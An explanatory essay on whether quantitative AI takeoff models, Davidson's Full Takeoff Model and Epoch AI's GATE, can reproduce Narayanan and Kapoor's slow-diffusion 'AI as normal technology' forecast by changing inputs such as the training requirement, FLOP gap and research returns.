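# Can quantitative AI takeoff models express the slow-diffusion view by changing their inputs?

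## The slow-diffusion forecast and what it would take to reproduce it

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from doing a small part of the world's work to doing most or all of it. Two mathematical models of that period, Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (2023) and GATE (2025), from the research institute Epoch AI, turn assumptions about computing power, research and automation into a forecast of how fast AI transforms the economy. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, use no equations and make a very different forecast, called the normal-technology view. They expect AI to change the economy over decades, through the ordinary process by which people invent a technology, build products with it and gradually adopt it.

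The two sides might disagree only about the values of some inputs, in which case a takeoff model with slower values could reproduce the forecast of decades. They might also disagree about what belongs in the model, which no choice of values would resolve. To tell which, we need a fairly exact statement of the slow forecast and some idea of how the models work.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor forecast

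In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that transformative economic and social effects will be slow, "on the timescale of decades". They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. They expect a delay between AI gaining capabilities and those capabilities changing the economy and society, but they do not expect AI to stop improving. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they tell readers that a disappointing new model is no reason to adopt their view and that a breakthrough is no reason to abandon it.

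They divide that stretch into stages. Invention produces new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns methods into products. Adoption is the decision of a person, team or firm to use a product, and diffusion is the wider spread through firms and institutions, including the reorganisation they need in order to benefit. Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, attach an example, a kind of evidence and a set of speed limits to each stage:

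| Stage | Example | Evidence of progress | Speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers herd around popular ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Uplift studies, which test how much a tool helps professionals | The last mile from model to product; capable systems that are not yet reliable |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves; safety |
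| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Organisational change; laws and norms |

Safety concerns slow the adoption of AI for the most consequential uses. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier helped list about 50 applications in which institutions use machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment. Most relied on decades-old statistical techniques, and none used anything as recent as the transformer, the design behind today's language models. One reason for caution is that a tool can do well in tests and then fail in use. The software company Epic sold a sepsis prediction tool that looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics, which physicians do to treat sepsis, so the tests gave the tool information from after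 the point when a prediction would have been useful.

In less dangerous work, the limit is how fast people and organisations change their habits. The essay supports this with the history of electrification. The economic historian Paul David found that the productivity benefits of electric power did not appear in the statistics until nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned whole factories around production lines, which required new ways of organising, hiring and training workers.

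Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that AI has to learn from real-world experience, which is slow to gather. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, mastered chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of driving, collecting data and driving better, but this took more than two decades because larger trials put more people at risk. Much of an organisation's knowledge is unwritten, so AI developers may have to repeat the learning in each sector, and sometimes in each firm. New knowledge in medicine or economic policy requires experiments on people, and societies will not let anyone expand these freely.

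*Lab vs. Life*, an outside summary that Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed in draft, raises two objections on behalf of the fast camp. AI might adapt itself to existing jobs, whereas earlier technologies forced firms to rearrange jobs, and a few quick adopters might drive slower competitors out of business. The first objection challenges the basis of the electricity analogy. Firms spent David's 40 years largely on rebuilding factories, so there is no obvious reason to expect the same delay for a technology that needs no rebuilding.

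Their answer so far rests on software engineering, where AI is furthest along and regulation is light. In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) describe knowledge work as a sandwich of deciding, executing and delivering. They argue that AI compresses the middle layer, but that better capabilities alone will not compress the outer two. In Yascha Mounk's interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary* (2026), Narayanan puts each layer at very roughly a third of the work. He says that AI already writes most code, that the number of employed software engineers is still growing, and that the outer layers have if anything expanded to fill the time saved.

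If AI cut the execution third to nothing and the other two layers stayed the same, each worker would need two thirds of the old time per project and could finish one and a half times as many. That is a large gain for a profession, but further improvement in code-writing could not increase it. Mounk replies that firms built around AI from the start might need much less human deciding and delivering, which would raise this limit. The employment figures are evidence against the prediction of mass layoffs at some capability threshold. But takeoff models forecast output as well as jobs, and headcount can grow whether engineers' output is growing slowly or quickly, so the figures don't show whether the limit would rise.

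### Where there are numbers

The slow-diffusion forecast is about timing but gives few dates. Narayanan and Kapoor say they describe the median outcome as they see it and have not tried to quantify probabilities. They give no growth rate for the economy, no share of tasks that AI will do by a given year, and no adoption curve. They decline to offer scenarios when critics ask what the world will look like in 2035 or 2045.

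Narayanan and Kapoor's figures mostly concern the past and present. The essay cites a survey by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, in which 40% of US adults were using generative AI in August 2024. Most used it so seldom that it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of all work hours, raising labour productivity by an estimated 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Each productivity figure is a quarter of the matching figure for hours, which implies a 25% gain in the hours when people used AI. If that gain spread to every work hour over 30 years, productivity growth would rise by about three quarters of a percentage point a year. This calculation gives a sense of the scale of a gradual forecast, but it is based on 2024 usage, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to become far more advanced.

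The guide has a similar figure from inside the industry. Almost a year after OpenAI released its first "thinking" models in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. Numbers like this show that access to a capability is a poor measure of its use, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue. They are weaker evidence of how long the gap between access and use lasts. The guide also notes that use of the thinking models rose dramatically once OpenAI had ChatGPT choose the model automatically, so in this case a change to the product removed much of the delay.

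Narayanan and Kapoor make two firmer claims in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, 2025), a joint statement with the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon far surpasses humans. They expect that humans will outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. They also say that if developers build and deploy "strong AGI" within a decade, the normal-technology view has failed or is no longer useful. The statement defines strong AGI roughly as AI that can do virtually everything humans can do, as well as top humans but faster and cheaper.

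So a takeoff model that reproduced the forecast would have to show no complete automation before about 2035, many jobs that humans still do better than AI in about 2075, and gradual growth between those dates. Takeoff researchers often ask about explosive growth, meaning that world output grows by more than 30% a year. At 30% the economy would double in about 2.6 years, compared with about 23 years at 3%, which is close to its recent growth rate. Narayanan and Kapoor don't give a maximum growth rate, but they expect the kind of year-on-year improvement that electricity and the internet brought, which is far below 30%.

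### Six claims a model could be asked to match

The essay's slow-diffusion forecast depends mainly on six claims. The essay was not written as a model specification, and parts of it, such as the advice to policymakers, have no bearing on growth.

1. Economic effects take decades. Even a sudden advance in methods does not produce a sudden change in output.
2. Adoption trails capability. At any moment AI could do a good deal more than people and firms are using it for.
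3. AI research has speed limits of its own, among them herding around established ideas, shortages of hardware and a decline in open publication.
4. People move to new work as AI takes over the old. Much of the new work consists of specifying what AI should do and overseeing it.
5. What AI can do depends on experience of use and on institutions. Developers cannot bring it to full ability in a laboratory and release it finished.
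6. AI stays under human control.

The claims are not equally important to the forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss the limits on research at some length, then say that the rest of their argument holds even if AI methods could improve arbitrarily fast. They are less confident in a footnote in the guide, where they admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) defends the framework "unless and until" some such discontinuity arrives. Their critics on the *AI 2027* team, writing in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, expect a self-improvement loop to begin within two to ten years. Claim 3 therefore matters more to the forecast than the essay suggests,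 and a test of the models has to include it.

Claim 4 is stronger than it may sound, because Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI could eventually automate most cognitive tasks, much as machines now do most physical work, and might one day do every task that humans do today. They argue that the tasks people do will have changed by then. When a machine does a task cheaply, the price of that task falls, people turn to what machines do not yet do, and the set of economically valuable tasks shifts. On this account, human jobs survive because the work is new, though AI may well have taken all of the old work.

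Claim 6 differs from the others because it is partly advice. The guide calls the view "as much a prescription as a prediction". Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to favour controllable AI, because poorly controlled systems make too many mistakes to be worth buying, and they want regulation to favour it too. They also note that a reader can accept their economics and reject their case on safety, or the reverse. A model that matched the first four claims but left out control would still capture a coherent part of the view.

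Claims 2 and 5 are in slight tension. Under claim 2, capability advances first and adoption follows at its own pace. Under claim 5, capability depends on adoption, because developers can improve earlier stages only with feedback from later ones. Both can be true if "capability" means something different in each. A language model's score on a bar exam can rise quickly without law firms' help, but its ability to practise law may depend on years of use inside them. Narayanan and Kapoor's view in the Asterisk statement, that any notion of AGI is a joint property of a system and its environment, fits the second sense. Anyone who puts the slow-diffusion view into equations has to choose between these two meanings.

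### How a takeoff model works

A takeoff model is a chain of equations that a computer works through year by year. It begins with physical computation, the number of arithmetic operations that AI developers can afford to run for training. Better algorithms get more out of each operation, so modellers multiply physical computation by algorithmic efficiency and call the product effective compute. If chips deliver ten times as many operations and improved algorithms need only a tenth as many for the same result, effective compute grows a hundredfold, or by two orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

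The economy appears in such a model as a collection of tasks, and a rule called the automation function turns effective compute into the share of those tasks that AI can do. Two numbers largely fix its shape in Davidson's version. The training requirement is the effective compute that suffices to train AI able to do all the tasks. The effective FLOP gap is the distance, in orders of magnitude, between that point and the point at which AI can do a first substantial share, which Davidson sets at 20%. (A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation.)

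Dividing the width of the gap by the speed of crossing it gives a rough duration for the capability takeoff, the period in which the share of tasks that AI could do rises from partial to complete. If the gap is four orders of magnitude and effective compute grows tenfold every year, the crossing takes four years. These round numbers are illustrative and come from no published run. To make the crossing last 40 years, a user could widen the gap to 40 orders of magnitude, or slow growth in effective compute to a tenth of an order of magnitude a year, about 26%. A gap of eight orders of magnitude with growth of about 58% a year would also take 40 years.

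Another equation combines the tasks into output, and here a great deal depends on how well plentiful work of one kind can replace scarce work of another. Economists sum this up in a substitution parameter, rho. In a simple version of the equation, AI does a share *s* of tasks and people do the rest:

*Y* = [ *s* · *M*^ρ + (1 − *s*) · *H*^ρ ]^(1/ρ)

*Y* is output, *M* is the amount of work machines do on each of their tasks, and *H* is the amount people do on each of theirs. All three start at 1. If ρ is below zero and *M* grows without limit while *H* stays at 1, the machine term vanishes and output levels off at (1 − *s*)^(1/ρ). With half the tasks automated, that limit is 16 times the starting output if ρ is −0.25, twice if ρ is −1, and only about 1.41 times if ρ is −2. The further ρ is below zero, the tighter the bottleneck from the remaining human tasks. Full automation removes the bottleneck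 because no human tasks remain, which is why the last few tasks matter so much in these models.

The chain then forms a loop. Higher output pays for more chips, and AI that can do research tasks helps improve both chips and algorithms, so effective compute grows faster and AI takes over more tasks. This loop is the main reason modest-looking assumptions can produce very rapid growth. It also makes the simple division above, gap over speed, less reliable as AI does more of the research.

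A user of such a model can change its parameters, which are numbers such as the training requirement, the gap, rho and the rate of investment, but not its structural assumptions, which are built into the variables and equations themselves. Suppose that a model passes each task to AI in the year AI becomes able to do it. The impact takeoff, the period in which AI's actual effect on output and work goes from partial to complete, then has no delay of its own. No parameter can add one, because the equations don't include a delay between ability and use. Similarly, a model with a fixed list of tasks cannot represent the new occupations of claim 4.

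### Four results of comparing a claim with a model

Putting one of the six claims to a takeoff model can have four results.

- It needs a value inside the model's published range, meaning the span that the modellers themselves treat as plausible. The normal-technology view is then, on this point, a position within the model.
- It needs a value outside that range. The equations can still express the claim, and what remains is to ask how far outside the value lies and whether any evidence supports it.
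- It needs a new equation that relates quantities the model already contains, or nearly contains. A lag between the share of tasks AI could do and the share it does is the obvious example.
- It concerns a quantity for which the model has no counterpart. Narayanan says that somebody has to be accountable for the software a firm delivers. A modeller could invent a number for accountability, but no equation in a model of compute, tasks and output would say what makes it rise or fall.

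The line between the last two results is not perfectly sharp, because a modeller can add almost anything. Which result applies depends on whether the addition connects to something the model already computes and whether anyone could measure it.

A model must also satisfy the claims together, in the same run. Raising the training requirement far enough makes nearly any takeoff model delay economic transformation for decades, which satisfies claim 1. But it does so by keeping AI incapable for decades, which contradicts claim 2, because Narayanan and Kapoor forecast capable AI that people adopt slowly. Reproducing their forecast requires one set of inputs and equations in which the share of tasks AI could do rises well ahead of the share it actually does, and output follows the share it actually does.

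## The Full Takeoff Model under slow settings

Tom Davidson developed the Full Takeoff Model while working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and Epoch AI wrote the code. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, asked how many years would pass between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. He weighted each task by what people earned from doing it in 2020. A task counts as readily automatable when firms would profit from handing it to AI and could finish the engineering and reorganisation within a year if they made it a priority.

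A task that a firm would need ten years of rebuilding to automate therefore counts as one that AI cannot yet readily do. So the model represents some of the delay that Narayanan and Kapoor call diffusion as missing capability, and it includes no other deployment lag.

### One step of the model

Each step starts from the largest training run that developers carry out at that date:

*effective compute in the largest run = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on the run*

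Software here is the efficiency of training algorithms compared with those of 2020. The automation function converts the product, measured in effective FLOP, into a share of tasks. Under Davidson's best guesses, 10³² effective FLOP is enough to train AI that can perform 20% of cognitive tasks, and 10³⁶ is enough for all of them. The model interpolates between the two. Automation in the model also requires enough chips to run AI in the numbers needed to replace people, though this is rarely the limit.

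That share feeds into three production functions, one each for goods and services, hardware research and software research. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the mathematical summary on the model's website, defines each function as a combination of capital, labour, effective compute, the level of automation and general productivity. When AI takes over some tasks, people concentrate on the others, and output rises. Under Davidson's best guess for how much the remaining tasks limit output, automating half of the tasks multiplies output by 2 to 8, depending on how many copies of the AI are running. Automation raises research output in the same way. A fixed set of tasks is always done by machines and equipment (in software research, by computing power for experiments), so even an unlimited number of AI workers could not raise output without limit.

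More research then means better technology, by a rule that economists use for research in general:

*g(A) = r · g(R)*

*A* is the level of software or of FLOP per dollar, *R* is all the research effort accumulated so far, *g* is a growth rate and *r* is the return to research. Davidson estimated *r* at about 5 for hardware and 1.25 for software, so a doubling of accumulated hardware research brings about five doublings in FLOP per dollar. Both returns shrink towards zero as the technology approaches its physical limits. Higher output also provides more money for chips. The improved software, cheaper computation and larger budget then become inputs to the first equation in the next step.

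Rising human investment drives most of the progress at first. In his full-length *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson says that automation becomes a significant influence on hardware and software progress, relative to that investment, once AI has automated roughly 25% of cognitive tasks. It becomes a significant influence on training spending at about 45%, so the research half of the loop starts to matter well before the economic half.

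### Wake-up and the best guesses

In the model, investment grows faster after "wake up", Davidson's term for the moment when the relevant people notice how much AI could be worth. He places it at the point where AI could readily automate 6% of tasks. Before then, human labour and capital in hardware research grow at about 4% a year, and labour in software research grows at about 20%. Afterwards, these rates rise to 17% and 25%. The largest training run's share of the world's AI chips also roughly triples each year until it reaches a cap, and world spending on chips doubles about every three years.

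Davidson based these rates on evidence such as semiconductor revenue, the time it takes to build a chip factory and the expansion of munitions production in wartime. He does not model why anyone would invest, and calls his assumptions here "hacky". The trigger is a capability, so modeled investment doesn't depend on whether customers have adopted the technology.

The training requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms comes from Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors report, which estimates the computation needed for advanced AI partly by comparison with biological systems. Her median estimate for AI that transforms the economy was 10³⁵ FLOP. Davidson multiplied this by ten because he thought that AI able to do every cognitive task would be harder to build.

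Davidson's best guess for the effective FLOP gap between AI that can do a fifth of tasks and AI that can do all of them is 4 orders of magnitude, with anything from 1 to 8 plausible. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much effective compute to train as GPT-2, and he guessed that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which would make it about 5 orders of magnitude. Evidence from brain size points to a smaller gap. Among humans, a 10% larger brain goes with about 5 extra IQ points, and if that relationship held over a tenfold increase, 1 or 2 orders of magnitude would be enough. But this comparison treats ability as a single scale, and the main reason to think the gap is wide is that AI is far better at some tasks than at others.

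The need to reorganise firms shortens the takeoff, which readers of Narayanan and Kapoor might not expect. If a firm has to rebuild its workflow before AI can take over a fifth of a job, then AI that could do so within a year arrives late, perhaps only shortly before AI that can do the whole job with no rebuilding. This narrows the gap between the two. The *Takeoff speeds report* adds that if crossing the gap took many decades, firms would have time to rearrange work for partial automation. Davidson put little weight on that possibility because his framework had AI crossing even a wide gap in under 20 years. Someone who assumed a slow crossing could use the same reasoning to defend a wide gap, and the two assumptions would support each other.

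### What the model gave in 2023

Davidson began with a toy model that left out automation by assuming that developers used their AI only for demonstrations. Effective compute in the largest run grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year while the run takes a rising share of the world's chips, and by about 0.4 a year once that share stops rising. The larger share accounts for one of the four orders of magnitude in the gap. The other three accumulate at 0.4 a year, so crossing the gap takes about 8 years. Extra bottlenecks in the full model lengthen this to 12 years, and automation of research and production then shortens it to 5.

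He and Epoch also ran a Monte Carlo analysis of 10,000 simulations, randomly drawing each input from between a conservative and an aggressive value.

| Estimate | Years from 20% to 100% of tasks |
|---|---|
| Toy model, no automation | 8 |
| Full model, automation switched off | 12 |
| Full model, best guesses | 5 |
| Monte Carlo, median | 2.9 |
| Monte Carlo, 90th percentile | 12.5 |
| Monte Carlo, 99th percentile | 28 |

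The median is below the best-guess result partly because the analysis excluded combinations in which AI could already have automated more than 1% of the economy, which removed many of the wide gaps. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives slightly slower figures, with a median takeoff of 3.6 years instead of the report's 2.9, and full automation in 2045 instead of 2043.

The published output therefore includes a takeoff lasting nearly three decades in about one run in a hundred. The percentiles probably understate how often the model produces such long takeoffs, because they cover only runs in which AI could automate everything by 2100. In at least a tenth of all runs, it could not. For example, the table would omit a takeoff that began in 2060 and lasted 50 years.

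Davidson, the model's author, gave long takeoffs more probability than the model did. He kept a median of 3 years but put a 10% chance on a takeoff of 20 years or more, mainly because the model leaves out ordinary frictions in developing and deploying AI.

### Which inputs matter most

To rank the inputs, Davidson and Epoch moved each one from its conservative to its aggressive value while holding the others still. For the length of takeoff the order was:

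1. the training requirement
2. the effective FLOP gap
3. the parallelisation penalty, meaning how much effort goes to waste when more researchers work at once
4. the return to software research
5. how much easier AI research is to automate than other work
6. how much the tasks that AI cannot do hold back research
7. how far longer thinking by an AI can make up for a smaller training run

*An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, Epoch AI's announcement of the public version, calls this a "superficial sensitivity analysis". Changing one input at a time can't show what happens when several are slow together, which is the case a slow forecast depends on.

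The top two inputs are still guesses. Nobody can observe the training requirement until someone trains such a system, or measure the gap until AI reaches its lower end. Surveys of how much people use AI can't show whether it has, because the lower end is about what AI could readily do. In a second Monte Carlo analysis, with a median requirement of about 10³¹, Davidson found a 1% chance of full automation by late 2024 and a 10% chance by 2027. Late 2024 has passed without full automation, which counts slightly against the lowest requirements.

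Experience has been more informative about the inputs lower on the list. Narayanan's account of software engineering in 2026 is relevant to the fifth and sixth. In his account, AI writes most code, while people still decide what to build and answer for the result. Because coding is a large part of AI research, this supports Davidson's assumption that research automates early. It also suggests that the remaining human tasks are a bottleneck. On the seventh, Davidson cited an OpenAI finding that generating 100 solutions to a maths problem and picking the best helped as much as using a model 30 times larger. OpenAI has since sold "thinking" models, which spend more computation on each answer. Longer thinking can clearly replace some training, but nobody knows how much of the last stretch to full automation it could replace. Later models of software progress cover the fourth input in more detail.

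### What a 30-year takeoff would need

The toy model is simple enough to run backwards. If *G* is the gap in orders of magnitude and *v* is the yearly speed once the share of chips has stopped rising, the length of the takeoff in years is

*T = (G − 1) / v*

The figures below are arithmetic from this formula. None of them is a run of the full model.

| Gap (orders of magnitude) | Speed (orders of magnitude a year) | Takeoff in years |
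|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4 | 7.5 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 17.5 |
| 9 | 0.4 | 20 |
| 13 | 0.4 | 30 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 30 |
| 9 | 0.27 | 30 |

A gap of 13 is well above the ceiling of about 9 that Davidson gives. He reached the ceiling by subtraction. He thought that a training run of 10²⁷ effective FLOP, about 300 times the largest of the time, would still fall short of the 20% mark, and 10³⁶ is 9 orders of magnitude above that. (His summary also gives a bound of 7.5 from the size of the largest run alone, but its own figures imply about 11.5, and the full report has 12.)

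The ceiling depends on the assumed requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP for full automation. Davidson acknowledges this in his strongest case for a slow takeoff, where he suggests inferring the requirement from the gap instead. Someone with good reason to believe the gap is 13 orders of magnitude should conclude that full automation needs at least 10⁴⁰ FLOP.

Davidson offers two historical comparisons that might supply such grounds. The first is that AI took decades to cross the range of human ability in chess, Go and draughts, although he notes that the range is much narrower among players who earn a living from these games. The second, from a companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, is that we may have automated more than 80% of the cognitive tasks people did in 1700, when most people farmed, using methods that came nowhere near automating the rest. If AI worked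 through today's tasks in the same way over many decades, he writes, it might feel like "progress as normal". Narayanan and Kapoor expect something close to this, which in Davidson's terms is a very wide gap.

The alternative is a speed of 0.1 orders of magnitude a year, or annual growth of about 26%. After wake-up in the toy model, spending on chips contributes about 0.10 orders of magnitude a year, software about 0.14, and cheaper hardware about 0.10 at first and more later. The speed would be roughly 0.1 if spending kept doubling every three years but chips and algorithms stopped improving.

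Even Davidson's figure for software, a doubling every 2.5 years, was cautious. The companion post cites estimates of 16 months and 10 months for image recognition. At 16 months, software alone would supply more than 0.2. The normal-technology view doesn't imply a stall this severe, since Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI methods to keep improving.

Moderate inputs can combine to produce a 30-year takeoff. The *Takeoff speeds report* calculates the speeds implied by Cotra's best guesses as 0.36 orders of magnitude a year at first and 0.26 once a single training run costs 1% of American GDP. At 0.26, crossing a gap of 8 orders of magnitude takes about 31 years. That speed already includes all growth in spending, so a larger share of chips does not add a separate order of magnitude. Both the speed of 0.26 and the gap of 8 were in print by 2023.

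But this calculation leaves out AI's contribution to its own development, which made takeoff about 2.5 times as fast in Davidson's simulations. That would shorten the 31 years to about 12. For a takeoff to last 30 years with that acceleration, it would have to last 75 years without it. In the toy formula, this requires a gap of 31, or a gap of 4 crossed at 0.04 orders of magnitude a year. The factor of 2.5 comes from simulations with far more ordinary settings and may not hold at such extremes. Still, it suggests that published inputs allow a slow takeoff if the research loop is switched off, but that a loop as strong as Davidson's would require inputs far outside the published range.

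### Raising the requirement and widening the gap

The most obvious slow setting is a higher training requirement, which mostly delays the takeoff. If the requirement rises from 10³⁶ to 10³⁹ FLOP and the gap stays at 4 orders of magnitude, AI that can do a fifth of tasks needs 10³⁵ FLOP instead of 10³². At 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, the takeoff starts and ends about 7.5 years later.

The takeoff itself lengthens only if developers reach it with less room to devote a larger share of the world's chips to one training run. With no room left, they cross all 4 orders of magnitude at the slower speed, which takes 10 years, and raising the requirement further adds nothing in the toy model. With plenty of room they could cover the whole gap at the initial 0.7 a year, in about 6 years. A low requirement also limits how wide the gap can be, and in the analysis with a median of 10³¹ the median takeoff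 fell to 1.7 years. The training requirement can therefore come first in the ranking and yet be a poor way to produce a takeoff of several decades. (In the full model, hardware research could also run into physical limits, but according to the *Takeoff speeds report* this makes little difference unless those limits are quite near.)

Even the effect on dates can be modest. In Davidson's model, AI becomes able to automate nearly all cognitive work in 2038 with a requirement of 10³³ and a gap of 3, in 2044 with 10³⁶ and a gap of 4, and in 2050 with 10³⁹ and a gap of 6. Raising the requirement a millionfold and doubling the gap therefore delays the date by 12 years.

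Widening the gap, surprisingly, brings full automation forward. If the requirement stays at 10³⁶ and the gap grows from 4 to 8 orders of magnitude, the requirement for AI that can do a fifth of tasks drops from 10³² to 10²⁸. That AI comes much sooner and starts helping with research sooner, so full automation also comes sooner. Scott Alexander's essay *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* makes the same point with two curves of AI capability, where the curve for the "slow" takeoff is higher at every point.

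When Davidson narrowed the gap in the model and kept the requirement fixed, takeoff became two years shorter and full automation came three years later. At the same rate, widening the gap to stretch the best-guess takeoff from 5 years to 29 would bring full automation forward by 36 years, from 2044 to 2008. Davidson didn't offer the ratio for changes that large, but the impossible date shows that producing a slow forecast requires changing the requirement as well as widening the gap.

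So both the gap and the requirement have to rise. In the companion post, Davidson reports that he found it hard to get a takeoff of more than 10 years without a requirement of at least 10³⁸ FLOP. Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast implies a takeoff much longer than 10 years. If AI could do a fifth of tasks in 2030, at 10²⁷ FLOP, and could not do all of them until 2075, the toy formula gives a gap of 19 orders of magnitude and a requirement of 10⁴⁶ FLOP, still assuming that AI does not help with research.

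### Other reasons for later dates

Davidson's dates could be too early even if he is right about the feedback loop, because his model multiplies software, hardware and money but has no term for training data. Text written by AI could fill the web and degrade the models that developers later train on it. Publishers could withdraw their archives or win copyright cases, and doctors or actors could stop developers from using records of their work. Davidson lists data among the model's limitations, and adds that takeoff could be faster if developers can increase the supply quickly. A data shortage limited to certain professions would support the slow forecast more than a general shortage, because it would delay automation of the last tasks but not the first, widening the gap between them.

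The methods of 2020 may also be unable to produce AI that reasons reliably about unfamiliar situations, however much compute they use. Progress would then have to wait for new ideas, whose timing is unpredictable. Davidson's framework treats every new idea as a reduction in the compute required, so a user could represent this wait only by raising that requirement. Tests of 2023 language models are weak evidence about this possible limit, because developers have since replaced those models several times.

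Automation might add less to output than the model predicts. A firm can profit from replacing a worker with AI that does the job somewhat worse but costs far less, and displaced workers may need years to find equally productive jobs. Davidson assumes that AI at least matches human output on each task it takes over, and that people move to other tasks immediately. Weaker growth would leave less money for chips. The effect on takeoff is probably small, though, because automation has little influence on training budgets until AI does nearly half of all tasks, and by then AI has been speeding up research for some time.

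Duplicated research could be a bigger drag. The model raises research effort to a power λ below 1, so doubling the number of researchers yields about 1.6 times as much useful work if λ is 0.7, but only 1.15 times as much if λ is 0.2. Secrecy between competing companies and countries is a reason to choose a low value. The *Takeoff speeds report* shows that a low λ matters less than it seems to when research grows steadily. A lower λ means that past researchers achieved their results with less useful work, so the estimated return *r* goes up and cancels the change. The lower λ still lengthens the delay between faster spending and faster progress. AI researchers might also avoid part of the penalty, since a few copies running very fast duplicate less work than many running slowly.

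If a war over Taiwan, where factories make most of the world's most advanced chips, set the industry back two years, full automation would come about two years later. The takeoff itself would take longer only if the war happened during it. Most of these arguments likewise postpone full automation by some years, and only the ones about data and duplicated effort could slow the takeoff from start to finish.

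### Huge effects, moderate requirements and decades of takeoff

Davidson uses this to argue against a very slow takeoff. He finds it hard to believe three claims together: that AI will be worth tens or hundreds of trillions of dollars a year before it can do everything, that the training requirement is not extremely large, and that decades will separate those huge effects from full automation. Such effects would attract huge investment, and AI would speed up research, so the largest training run would grow rapidly. If the requirement were moderate, developers would then reach full automation within about ten years.

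His estimates support this. He estimates that AI able to do a fifth of cognitive tasks could add about $10 trillion a year to world output. If such AI requires at least 10²⁷ FLOP and full automation requires 10³⁶, the toy formula allows at most 20 years between them, or 8 if progress accelerates by a factor of 2.5. But the three beliefs are logically compatible, because at a speed of 0.1 orders of magnitude a year the same gap would take 80 years.

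The argument depends most on the step from economic effects to faster AI progress. Farm machinery had enormous effects, but it did not help design better machinery. More spending may not speed up AI progress much either, because chip factories are hard to build and new researchers take years to become useful, as Davidson points out. His conclusion is safest if AI does a large part of AI research, which is also the development that Narayanan and Kapoor say would be most likely to prove them wrong.

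Of the three beliefs, the moderate training requirement is the one the normal-technology view most clearly rejects. Narayanan and Kapoor accept a timeline of decades, since they hold that humans will outperform AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. They compare AI with electricity, so they also accept that its effects will eventually be huge. But they expect these effects to build up slowly, which would make the rush of investment less frantic. Their fallback is that most of their argument would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast. In that case, they grant Davidson his fast takeoff in capability and place the decades of delay after it, in adoption.

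They reject a moderate requirement because they think the ability to practise law or medicine comes partly from years of use inside institutions, so no amount of training computation, however large, is sufficient by itself. Cotra's framework can represent this possibility, because it lets a user put some probability on "no amount would be enough". In Davidson's model, however, full automation would never arrive, and AI would still learn nothing from its years in hospitals and law firms.

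## GATE under slow settings

In Davidson's model, spending on AI grows at preset rates that jump after wake-up. In GATE, a decision-maker who looks decades ahead chooses the spending. GATE also makes rapid expansion expensive and has optional frictions for workers and investors, so a forecaster who expects slow diffusion can change several things that Davidson's model does not include. *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2025) sets out the equations and gives each input a default value and a permitted range. In Epoch AI's online "playground", anyone can change the inputs and run the model.

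### Three modules and a planner

The first module turns spending on chips, hardware research and software research into effective compute. Better software improves every chip already running, while better hardware improves only chips bought afterwards. About 30% of chips fail or go out of date each year. Developers use the compute either to train AI, which widens the range of tasks it can do, or to run it.

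The second module, the automation function, sets the share of tasks that AI can do. The share starts at 10% in 2025. Above a threshold, it rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, and it reaches 100% at the training requirement. Using more computation to run a task can replace some training. By default, the increase can be up to 100,000-fold, which has the same effect as about 300 times as much training.

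The third module combines work with capital to produce output:

*Y = A · W^(1−α−μ) · K^α · F^μ*

*Y* is world output and *K* is all capital other than computing. *F* is a factor that nobody can produce more of, such as land, and *A* is general productivity. The exponents set how much each input matters, with α at 0.35 and μ at 0 by default. *W* is the combined work done on all tasks:

*W = [ ∫ (workers on task i)^ρ di ]^(1/ρ)*

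The integral sums over tasks, which GATE numbers from 0 to 1 in order of difficulty. Labor on each task is the number of human workers plus, if AI can do the task, the number of AI workers. The number of AI workers on a task is the computation used to run AI on it, divided by the computation needed to match one person.

GATE keeps *A* constant, so it leaves out ordinary productivity growth. If AI never improved, the model's economy would grow only through population and investment. Growth from AI in GATE is therefore in addition to whatever the rest of science and industry would contribute.

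An imaginary planner runs the whole economy. Each year the planner divides output between consumption, ordinary capital, chips and the two kinds of research, and divides effective compute between training and running AI. The aim is to maximise the total value of consumption over time:

*∫ e^(−(β−n)t) · (c^(1−η) − 1)/(1 − η) dt*

Here *c* is consumption per person, *n* is population growth and β is a discount rate, 5% by default. The parameter η, 1.45 by default, sets how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. A computer finds the best plan for a horizon of about 160 years by guessing every year's choices and improving the guess step by step.

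GATE's planner knows from the start how much computation each task will take to automate, and the model has no competing firms or governments. These assumptions matter for a slow forecast because the planner spends heavily today on benefits still years away. Narayanan and Kapoor argue instead that firms find out what AI is good for by using it.

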